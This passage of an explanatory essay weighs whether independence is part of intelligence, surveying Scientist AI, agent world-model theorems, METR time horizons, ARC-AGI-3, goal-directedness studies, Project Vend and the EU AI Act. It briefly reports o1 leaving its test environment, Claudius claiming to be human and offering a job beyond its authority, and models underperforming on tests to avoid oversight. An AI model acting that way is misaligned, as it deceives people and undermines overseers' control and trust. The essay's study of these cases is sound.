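In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given the evidence. It can answer immediately, or a second component called the Explainer can first propose intermediate statements for it to evaluate. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor would evaluate the steps and could then give an answer with higher confidence than its first guess.

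In the third stage, ordinary program code selects the questions for the Predictor and determines whether to release the answers. It also uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. If the chance of harm were 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 1 in 100 with it, releasing the answer would multiply the odds by about 100, so a tenfold limit would block it.

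Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and customers who read the forecast withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, the Predictor could learn to make forecasts that make themselves come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it only to explain a fixed collection of data.

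The 2026 paper proves that, under stated assumptions, such training would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, which training does not encourage. The proof concerns safety and does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds around the Predictor. How intelligent the Predictor would become depends on separate assumptions about how closely training can approach the correct probabilities.

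The Scientist AI design prevents the Predictor from choosing actions in the world, but the system still makes choices about how it reasons. The Explainer selects which statements are worth considering, and the surrounding code supplies whatever agency creative thinking requires. If Scientist AI worked well, it would be strong evidence that a machine can be highly intelligent without acting on the world, but no evidence that a machine can be highly intelligent without choosing how to carry out its tasks.

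The Predictor could also recover part of the advantage that Gwern sees in choosing data. Bengio and colleagues say that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In the glue example, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the glue holds at each temperature, and a few lines of code would pick the temperature where that chance was closest to 50%. A person could then run the test.

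Somebody could turn the system into an agent with a similar loop, by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out each answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and want technical and legal safeguards against it. Like the script that sends "go" to a chess engine, the loop makes the system more independent without adding to what the Predictor knows.

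### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. In September 2026, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the Canadian and German governments had committed C$300 million, part of it for computing power.

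The published work is still mainly theory. The 2026 paper specifies requirements for the software that separates claims from facts but doesn't give a finished method for meeting them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments that could test that paper's assumptions. According to *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article by Be Giant, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027.

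The first of those products is meant to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions, and Bengio says such a monitor must be at least as smart as the agents it watches. If Gwern is right about outer choices, a machine that never learns from its own actions will fall behind those agents and become a poor monitor. Comparing the two kinds of system, with similar computing power, would be the most direct test of the dispute, but LawZero has not yet trained a Scientist AI on that scale.

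### What a capable agent must know

A mathematical result appears to tie agency and intelligence more closely together. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many different multi-step goals must have learned a model of its world. The paper defines a *world model* as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

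The proof assumes that the world has a limited number of situations, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that it can get from any of them to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities never change, that someone gives the agent a goal, such as reaching one place and then another, and that the agent succeeds at least some fixed fraction as often as the best possible agent would.

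The proof works by offering the agent pairs of goals. For example, suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on 30 percent of pushes. An experimenter who doesn't know that figure lets the robot choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes. One goal is for the door to open at most *r* times, and the other is for it to open more than *r* times. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen.

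A good agent will choose "more than 10" if *r* is 10 and "at most 60" if *r* is 60. As the experimenter raises *r* one step at a time, the best possible agent switches at 30, because from there on "at most" is the more likely result. The experimenter can infer from the switch that the door opens about 30 percent of the time. By repeating this for every action in every situation, the experimenter can reconstruct how the world works from the agent's choices alone.

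A less reliable agent switches less precisely, so the estimate is rougher. Richens and colleagues show that its error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

where *P* is the true probability, *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and *δ* (delta) measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. A *δ* of 0.9 means that it is sure to succeed only a tenth as often.

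| Longest goal (*n*) | Shortfall (*δ*) | Largest error when *P* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 sub-goals | 0 | 0.06 |
| 101 sub-goals | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 sub-goals | 0.9 | 0.02 |

An agent that can handle long enough goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails. An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not contain one. For example, if its goal is to light a lamp, it has to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely any button is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could work out these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chose perfectly.

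The main theorem shows that an agent with this range of abilities must contain a world model, but a system may contain a world model without being an agent. A tide table, for example, predicts sea levels but doesn't choose actions. The theorem therefore can't show that Scientist AI would have to become an agent to understand the world.

The theorem also doesn't require the agent to choose its own goals, since the agent receives each goal from outside. The theorem doesn't show how the agent acquired its model, or whether the agent uses the model to plan.

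In an experiment in the same paper, Richens and colleagues trained agents in an invented world with 20 situations and five actions, using records of actions that a program had picked at random. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from those agents were more accurate, although every agent failed completely at some goals. The agents learned how their world worked without choosing their data, but that world was small enough for random actions to cover fairly well. Gwern's example of the robot arm suggests that random actions would cover a large world badly.

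*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds that the agent can see only in part. It also shows that the agent can be less versatile, because the proof needs only goals that combine two alternatives. Both changes bring the result closer to real systems, but neither shows that a system with a world model must be an agent.

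Knowledge makes agency easier to add. Richens and colleagues note that someone with an accurate world model can use it to find good actions for any well-defined goal, without further practice. This helps explain why highly capable predictors may soon become agents, but someone still has to supply the goal and let the system act.

### Reasoning models

Language models offer some evidence on both kinds of choice. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers typically train it on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the attempts that succeed. Without being told which steps to take, it can learn when to try another method, check its work or stop.

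DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that such training raised one model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from about 16 percent to 71 percent. The model also learned to write much longer solutions. These results fit Gwern's claim that learning to make inner choices improves reasoning, but some of the gain might have come from the model's extensive practice at mathematics.

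Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem and found that the versions without this training solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. The training may therefore have taught the models to pick a good line of reasoning sooner, without giving them many new ones. That would still matter a great deal on Turing's view of what makes a good reasoner.

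These results leave open whether a system also needs outer choices. A model can solve a mathematics problem without changing anything in the world except the text it writes. Most of what it knows about the world comes from documents by people who did act, including those who ran experiments and sailed ships. Someone may have to act before such things can be known, but a system can then learn them without acting itself. Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject because a proof needs no laboratory. In chemistry, a model would need new experiments to go beyond the published results, though people could run them on its advice.

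Training a system to make inner choices may also affect its outer ones. The If Anyone Builds It page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of AI, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Since o1 had been given its task, the example shows an unexpected choice of means more than a choice of goals. Bengio also thinks that current training can produce unintended goals, but unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects that a different kind of training could avoid this and still produce a highly intelligent machine.

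## What tests of unsupervised AI systems measure

Some people take the middle position that independence is not part of intelligence but is good evidence of it. They accept that a machine could be intelligent even if people directed its every task. But they think a machine that finishes a hard job without help has given better evidence of its intelligence than one that needed help.

Success without help is stronger evidence of an AI system's ability than success with help. Suppose half of all AI systems are able and half are weak, and that working alone, able systems finish a certain project 60 percent of the time and weak ones 5 percent. If a system finishes the project alone, the probability that it is able rises from 50 to 92 percent. Now suppose a person corrects the systems' mistakes, so that able systems finish 90 percent of the time and weak ones 60 percent. Success then raises the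 probability only to 60 percent, because the person's corrections may explain it.

Failure is weaker evidence. In this example, able systems working alone fail 40 percent of the time, so a system that fails still has a 30 percent chance of being able.

Success without help is evidence of a system's intelligence. Running unsupervised is very weak evidence by itself, since a thermostat does it too. A test result is also evidence only about the decisions the system made itself, so we need to know who set the goal, who chose the means and who could step in.

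### Tasks that take people hours

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do alone is the *time horizon*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR sets the goal of each task, and the model decides how to reach it and works without help.

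Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR times people on the tasks and runs each model about eight times on each one. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is four hours and *b* is 1. The model then has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80 percent horizon, which METR also reports, is therefore only one hour. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about that figure.

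Time horizons have grown quickly. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks. It put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon well, it needs enough tasks that the model usually completes and enough that it usually fails.

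A long task may be hard for a model simply because it has many steps. If a model has a 1 percent chance of error at each of 100 steps, it will complete the task without error only 37 percent of the time. If it corrects half of its mistakes, it will succeed 61 percent of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Both are part of choosing effective means to a goal, which people on either side of the dispute can count as intelligence.

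The time horizon measures how large a job a model can manage, and is a poor measure of how much independence anyone gives it. A model with a horizon of 16 hours may finish such a task in minutes, and nobody need ever have left it to work alone for 16 hours. Jaques's time-span of discretion, by contrast, depends on how long a person's work goes unreviewed, and the length of Claude Code's turns shows how long the model actually works at a stretch.

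METR's original tasks all involved software engineering or research, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls an important limitation. A model could have a long time horizon in programming but a short one in kitchen design.

### Games without instructions

METR tells models what they are supposed to achieve, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions. The player has to explore, learn how each game works, infer what counts as winning, and then win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before releasing the games, and people can solve every one.

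ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls one of the abilities that the games test "goal-setting", but the designers have already decided what counts as winning. The test measures whether a player can discover the designers' goal. A player who chose her own goal, such as arranging the coloured squares into a pattern, would score nothing. Discovering a goal is harder than following instructions, and a system that can do it needs less direction than METR's tasks provide. But neither test can show whether systems that choose their own goals tend to be more intelligent.

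In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

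| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap at the maximum setting is still about 36 percentage points. Astra did better at the lowest setting with the second harness than at the highest setting with the first. On the games it solved with both harnesses at the same setting, it took less than a third as long with the second.

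Astra had the same independence in both harnesses. Nobody told it the goal, chose its moves, or stepped in. A score on an unsupervised test can therefore change greatly without any change in supervision, so it can't be a simple measure of independence.

Whether a test measures intelligence depends on which system one wants to assess. A detective who forgets each day's work overnight and has only her notebook in the morning may solve few cases because she is poor at detection or because she is poor at deciding what to write down. Restoring her memory would help show which. Astra solved almost everything once it kept its earlier reasoning, so an inability to discover goals was not the main reason for its lower score with the Standard harness.

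Still, deciding what to write down is a choice of means, and the Standard harness tests it. Astra developed its own shorthand for its notes. One note recorded a plan to extend one part of a mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in this way, and it uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The other harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. In one respect this is closer to how people took the test, since they kept their memories between moves.

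Comparisons are misleading when they mix scores from the two harnesses. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, many articles, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised Sol's scores. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. Strands Agents, which develops harness software, claims a similar improvement for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 percent without its software and, by the developers' own figure, 99.95 percent with it.

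With the second harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning from few actions. It still doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

### Abilities that a model leaves unused

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model can fail for want of memory. A model might also have everything it needs and not make full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this directly. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. Their measure is

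goal-directedness = (*actual* − *random*) / (*possible* − *random*)

- *actual* is the model's average result on the whole task.
- *random* is the average result of choosing actions at random.
- *possible* is the average result that the model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities.

A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as it can, so a weak model can still score 1.

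The tasks involved three to five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically around 10 percent of the height. Averaging four measurements of the same block halves the typical error.

To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues also asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured every block as accurately. Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, the simulation predicts 17, and the model's towers average 16. The model's goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

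In a second task, the model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. In the last task, it had to do all of this and measure the blocks too. The researchers set the goal of each task, and the model chose how to reach it.

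Most of the eight models didn't make full use of their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and one reading was 11.32 centimetres, which is taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but it didn't, and it built poor towers.

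Greater ability didn't consistently come with greater goal-directedness. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were almost perfect at building towers as instructed, but in the larger task they built no better than the other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes in the larger task, but they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

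This is the most direct evidence from AI that a system can have an ability without fully using it for its goal. In the psychologists' terms, the models' typical performance fell short of their maximal performance. This evidence supports the view that intelligence is an ability, but only if the models lacked something like effort rather than another ability. Combining several skills in one task may be an ability of its own, since Shallice and Burgess's patients did well on separate tests but badly at organising a few errands.

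To vary Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort, Everitt and colleagues told it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement worsened them, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed. Effort, or something that responds to encouragement as effort does, therefore explains part of the gap. An inability to combine skills might explain the rest. The researchers found that the models nearly always had a workable approach to the whole task, and that the length of the conversation didn't explain the gap. They add that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully.

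The study tested models available in March and April 2025 on a single kind of task. Reasoning models often invented the results of their own actions, so the researchers couldn't test them systematically. Today's models may behave differently. The measure also covers only goals that somebody else sets, so it can show that pursuing a goal differs from ability, but it provides no evidence about choosing a goal.

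### Research that starts from a question

Unlike a block tower problem, most of the decisions that employers want from experts don't have a right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more to decide. They used the central questions of two unpublished research papers so that the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The original papers' authors, who had spent months on these questions, graded the agents' papers as if for a leading AI conference.

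Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, 3,000 dollars for model usage, and additional money for experiments. It could choose its hypotheses, data and methods. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

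The agents ran into trouble after their first ideas failed. One had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five. The other gave up six approaches in 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and spent the remaining days arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for would work. One author called this conclusion a huge leap from a few failures. Another wrote that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

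The agents also sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which repeatedly rejected them and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. Each time, the agents added qualifications or weakened their claims. Neither started again, although both had the tools to do so and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This looks like a failure of independent judgement. The agents were free to change direction but didn't. An employer would think an engineer lacked judgement if she kept polishing a design after every reviewer had rejected it, even if she drew well. People who think intelligence includes choosing the means can fairly cite this result, because the agents were weak at the choices that the question left open.

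It does not similarly support choice of goals, since the researchers supplied the question and the standard. The design may have caused some of the failure, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and its developer's harness. This agent spent its 3,000 dollars in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found better data, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. The failures therefore don't seem specific to one model or harness, though two questions are too few to establish how general they are. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible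 bias. The study has no results from GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

### A shop with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave a model a longer and less tidy job. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces in part in *Project Vend*. It could look for suppliers, set prices and talk to customers, so it had a good deal of choice in how to make a profit.

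Claudius lost money running the shop. Employees talked it into selling goods at a loss, especially tungsten cubes, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought a better set-up and better models could fix most of the failures. Claudius had about as much independence on its first day as a new shop manager might hope for, but that independence was not evidence that it could manage a shop.

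Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the business was more successful. Newer models ran the shop, with software to track customers, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to set reminders. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. People still delivered the goods and had to approve purchases.

One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. It had been answering requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Once it had to check both before replying, its prices went up and its delivery dates became more realistic. The shop did better partly because Claudius had less choice in how it did the work. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But surgeons and pilots also use checklists, and doing better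 with one doesn't make them less intelligent.

Adding a second AI with authority over the first helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and could approve or refuse financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so the added supervision did not bring better judgement.

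Some of the remaining mistakes showed ignorance. The two were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Other mistakes showed too much trust. After an employee reported thefts, Claudius offered him a job as a security officer, which it had no authority to offer, at 10 dollars an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the AI manager, another employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and Claudius believed it. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius, apparently confusing naming the manager with electing one, announced that Mihir was now the chief executive.

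Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, so that they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius had a purpose, but it was partly the wrong one. A shop manager who gives her stock away to please people may still be able to work out a profitable price. Her losses reflect her motives as much as her ability, which is why Burt wanted to keep motives out of measurements of intelligence.

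### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing so far to Nilsson's employment test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created it to find out whether progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning carries over to paid work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours.

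In the Remote Labor Index, a written brief sets the goal, and the AI agent chooses how to meet it. The agent can't ask the client to clarify the brief, because the index excludes projects that require interaction with clients. Human experts then compare the agent's work with a freelancer's work on the same project and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest score published so far. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent.

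In an analysis of the earlier agents' failed projects, the most common fault was amateurish work, which affected 46 percent. Incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon, affected 36 percent, and damaged or unusable files affected 18 percent. Some projects had several faults. An amateurish drawing suggests a lack of ability, but an incomplete video might result from either a lack of ability or stopping early without checking. In one newer case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

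The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely examined it critically. It therefore added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. This improved the results. No person intervened, so the pair was as unsupervised as a single agent had been, but the second agent supervised the first and prompted it to check its work. Whether the system checked itself therefore depends on whether one counts the second agent as part of the system.

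The index also shows why one can't simply extend METR's curve to other work. Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, so these results don't provide a useful time horizon. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a very high score would not mean that machines could take over whole professions. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and decide which jobs to refuse, but an expert could score 100 percent by doing only the tasks provided.

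### What a failure shows

An agent may fail a test because it lacks an ability, lacks memory or information, or doesn't direct itself well. These causes can produce the same result. If an agent draws a floor plan without the bathroom door, it may be unable to read the client's sketch, may have lost the sketch from its memory, or may never have checked its plan. The best way to tell these causes apart is to change one thing and repeat the test.

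With ARC-AGI-3, restoring the model's memory removed nearly all the failures. Memory seems to have mattered less in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments. A fault in the harness wiped the agent's recent context 14 times in one run and five times in the other, yet the papers from the two runs had much the same weaknesses. But the agents also forgot or ignored instructions over time, including the limits on the paper's length, and the researchers blame this partly on how the agents condensed their records.

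Telling a model to continue, without giving it new information, can test whether it lacks self-direction. Kirgis and colleagues mention another test in which someone had to do this each time GPT-5.5 stopped before its time was up. A model that works well after each such prompt resembles Laplane's patients, who could think when another person got them started. In the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a few lines of code restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent kept going and made the same kinds of mistake, so a lack of persistence can't have been its main problem.

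The remaining failure is that the agents did not abandon a bad approach. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this reflects a lack of creativity, poor judgement, or a tendency to get locked into an early conclusion. An experimenter could tell an agent at that point to start afresh, without saying what to try instead. If the agent then did good research, it already had the ability and only needed to be told to change course. If its next idea were just as poor and it stuck to that one too, the agent would lack the ability.

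Low scores may also have a cause that none of these changes would reveal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research in which models underperformed in tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Such a model would be using its ability, memory and self-direction to fail the test. According to the same paper, good results are ambiguous too, because a system with its own aims might do what people want as long as that served them. An observer who saw only the system's finished work could tell that it was capable, but not whose goal it was pursuing.

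## What the criterion would include and exclude

One way to test a definition is to check whether it sorts particular cases sensibly. The table below applies each sense of independence to nine cases. A slime mould is a single-celled organism that creeps over rotting wood looking for food. AlphaFold is a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The fully paralysed person is awake and thinks clearly but can't move or speak.

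### Nine cases

| | Unsupervised execution | Choice of means | Choice of goals | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slime mould | Yes | A little | No | Yes, in the wild |
| Chess engine | Yes, within a move | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaFold | Yes, within a prediction | Doubtful | No | No |
| Chatbot that only answers | Yes, within an answer | Yes | No | No |
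| Coding agent | Yes, sometimes for most of an hour | Yes | No | No |
| Obedient expert | Yes, within a question | Yes | Not at work | No |
| Fully paralysed, lucid person | Only in thought | Only in thought | Yes | Rarely in practice |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, within the law |

A defining criterion is only a necessary condition, so it can be correct even if some unintelligent things meet it. Being an animal, for example, is necessary for being a cat, even though dogs are animals too. But the criterion is seriously flawed if it excludes something plainly intelligent.

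If the criterion is unsupervised execution, everything on the list meets it in some form, so it doesn't separate the expert from the thermostat. Adding a minimum length of time would favor the thermostat, because it runs for years without help while the expert stops at the end of each answer.

The criterion also excludes paralysed people if decisions have to be carried out through outward action. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that a brain has no less capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its intentions. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines an ordinary person inside a robot with superhuman strength and speed. The person can solve more problems, but nobody would say that he has become more intelligent. By the same reasoning, losing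 the use of one's body shouldn't make a person less intelligent.

The criterion works better if it requires a choice of means. It then excludes the thermostat, which has only one response to each reading, and includes both the expert and the paralysed person, who can still decide how to work through a problem in her head. The slime mould also qualifies, but only just. Some slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze by spreading along the passages and then withdrawing from dead ends. Chen points out that people wouldn't consider such an organism more intelligent than a human being even if it solved the maze faster, but this is not an objection to treating choice of means as a necessary condition for intelligence.

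AlphaFold is the hardest case for choice of means. It puts each protein through much the same series of calculations and doesn't obviously weigh one approach against another, yet it can predict in minutes a shape that might take a laboratory months to determine. A defender of the criterion could say that AlphaFold is extremely useful but not intelligent. Chen would have some sympathy with this, since he criticizes one definition of intelligence for including systems that forecast weather and earthquakes. The defender could instead say that AlphaFold does choose, because it settles on one shape out of an enormous number of possible ones. But a thermostat also settles on one of two possible outputs, so by that reasoning it might meet the criterion too.

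If independent decision-making means choosing one's own goals, the criterion excludes an obedient expert, along with most employees for most of the working day. A defender might answer that the expert chooses goals at home, or could choose them at work if her employer let her, and that having the capacity is enough. But the obvious test of that capacity is to ask her what would be worth doing, and a chatbot can often answer that question sensibly too, so it is hard to include the expert on these grounds without also including the chatbot.

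Users set the original goal for agentic AI systems, according to Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, though coding agents may look as if they choose goals. The paper contrasts GitHub Copilot, which watches a programmer's work and offers code as that work changes, with an analytical tool that works only when a person starts it. It also describes systems that break a large task, such as managing a meeting, into smaller ones. Because the user sets the original goal, these smaller goals are only means to it, like the decision to put London in the middle of the trip.

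Requiring final authority gives the strangest results. Nobody is entitled to overrule a slime mould in a forest, so it passes, while the expert fails. If a biologist brings the slime mould into her laboratory, she gains the right to decide what happens to it, so it fails too, though it is the same organism and solves the same mazes. The paralysed person may have a legal right to refuse treatment, but if she can't communicate, other people will decide for her. Courts can overrule even a company, and if that power counts, hardly anybody in a country with working courts has final authority over anything.

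A company is a difficult case for the criterion because it chooses its own goals and answers to few people, but its directors and staff do the thinking. A badly run company also chooses its goals as freely as a well-run one, so a company's independence reveals little about how intelligently its people run it.

The rival view, that intelligence is whatever an IQ test measures, also has trouble with the paralysed person. Chen notes that it implies people who can't take the test because of communication difficulties have no intelligence, although some of them may be more intelligent than people who can. Supporters of the view can avoid this by treating the test as evidence of an ability, which the paralysed person would have even though she can't show it.

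### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act makes independence a legal criterion. It applies to systems that are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Recital 12*, in the Act's preamble, explains that these levels mean "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

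The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make autonomy a necessary condition but set a very low bar for it. A system meets the condition if it produces an output that no person has controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person has to supply every input. *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, by CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations, uses ChatGPT as an example in explaining the condition. A chatbot that only answers questions therefore has enough autonomy, and so would the expert if she were a machine. The condition excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand.

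The system also doesn't have to choose its goals. The Commission says developers may write its objectives directly into the code, or they may be implicit in its training data or behaviour. The system doesn't have to keep learning either. The Act says only that it "may" adapt after deployment, and the Commission treats adaptiveness and autonomy as separate properties.

The requirement that a system infer how to produce its outputs does most of the excluding. The Act isn't meant to cover systems that carry out operations automatically under rules written solely by people. A simple thermostat has plenty of autonomy in the Act's sense, but its maker wrote its only rule, so it presumably falls outside the definition. The Commission's own examples of excluded systems include:

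- a database that finds all the customers who bought a certain product last month
- a chart of sales by region that doesn't recommend how to improve them
- a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be last week's average
- a machine-learning program that speeds up a physical model of clouds.

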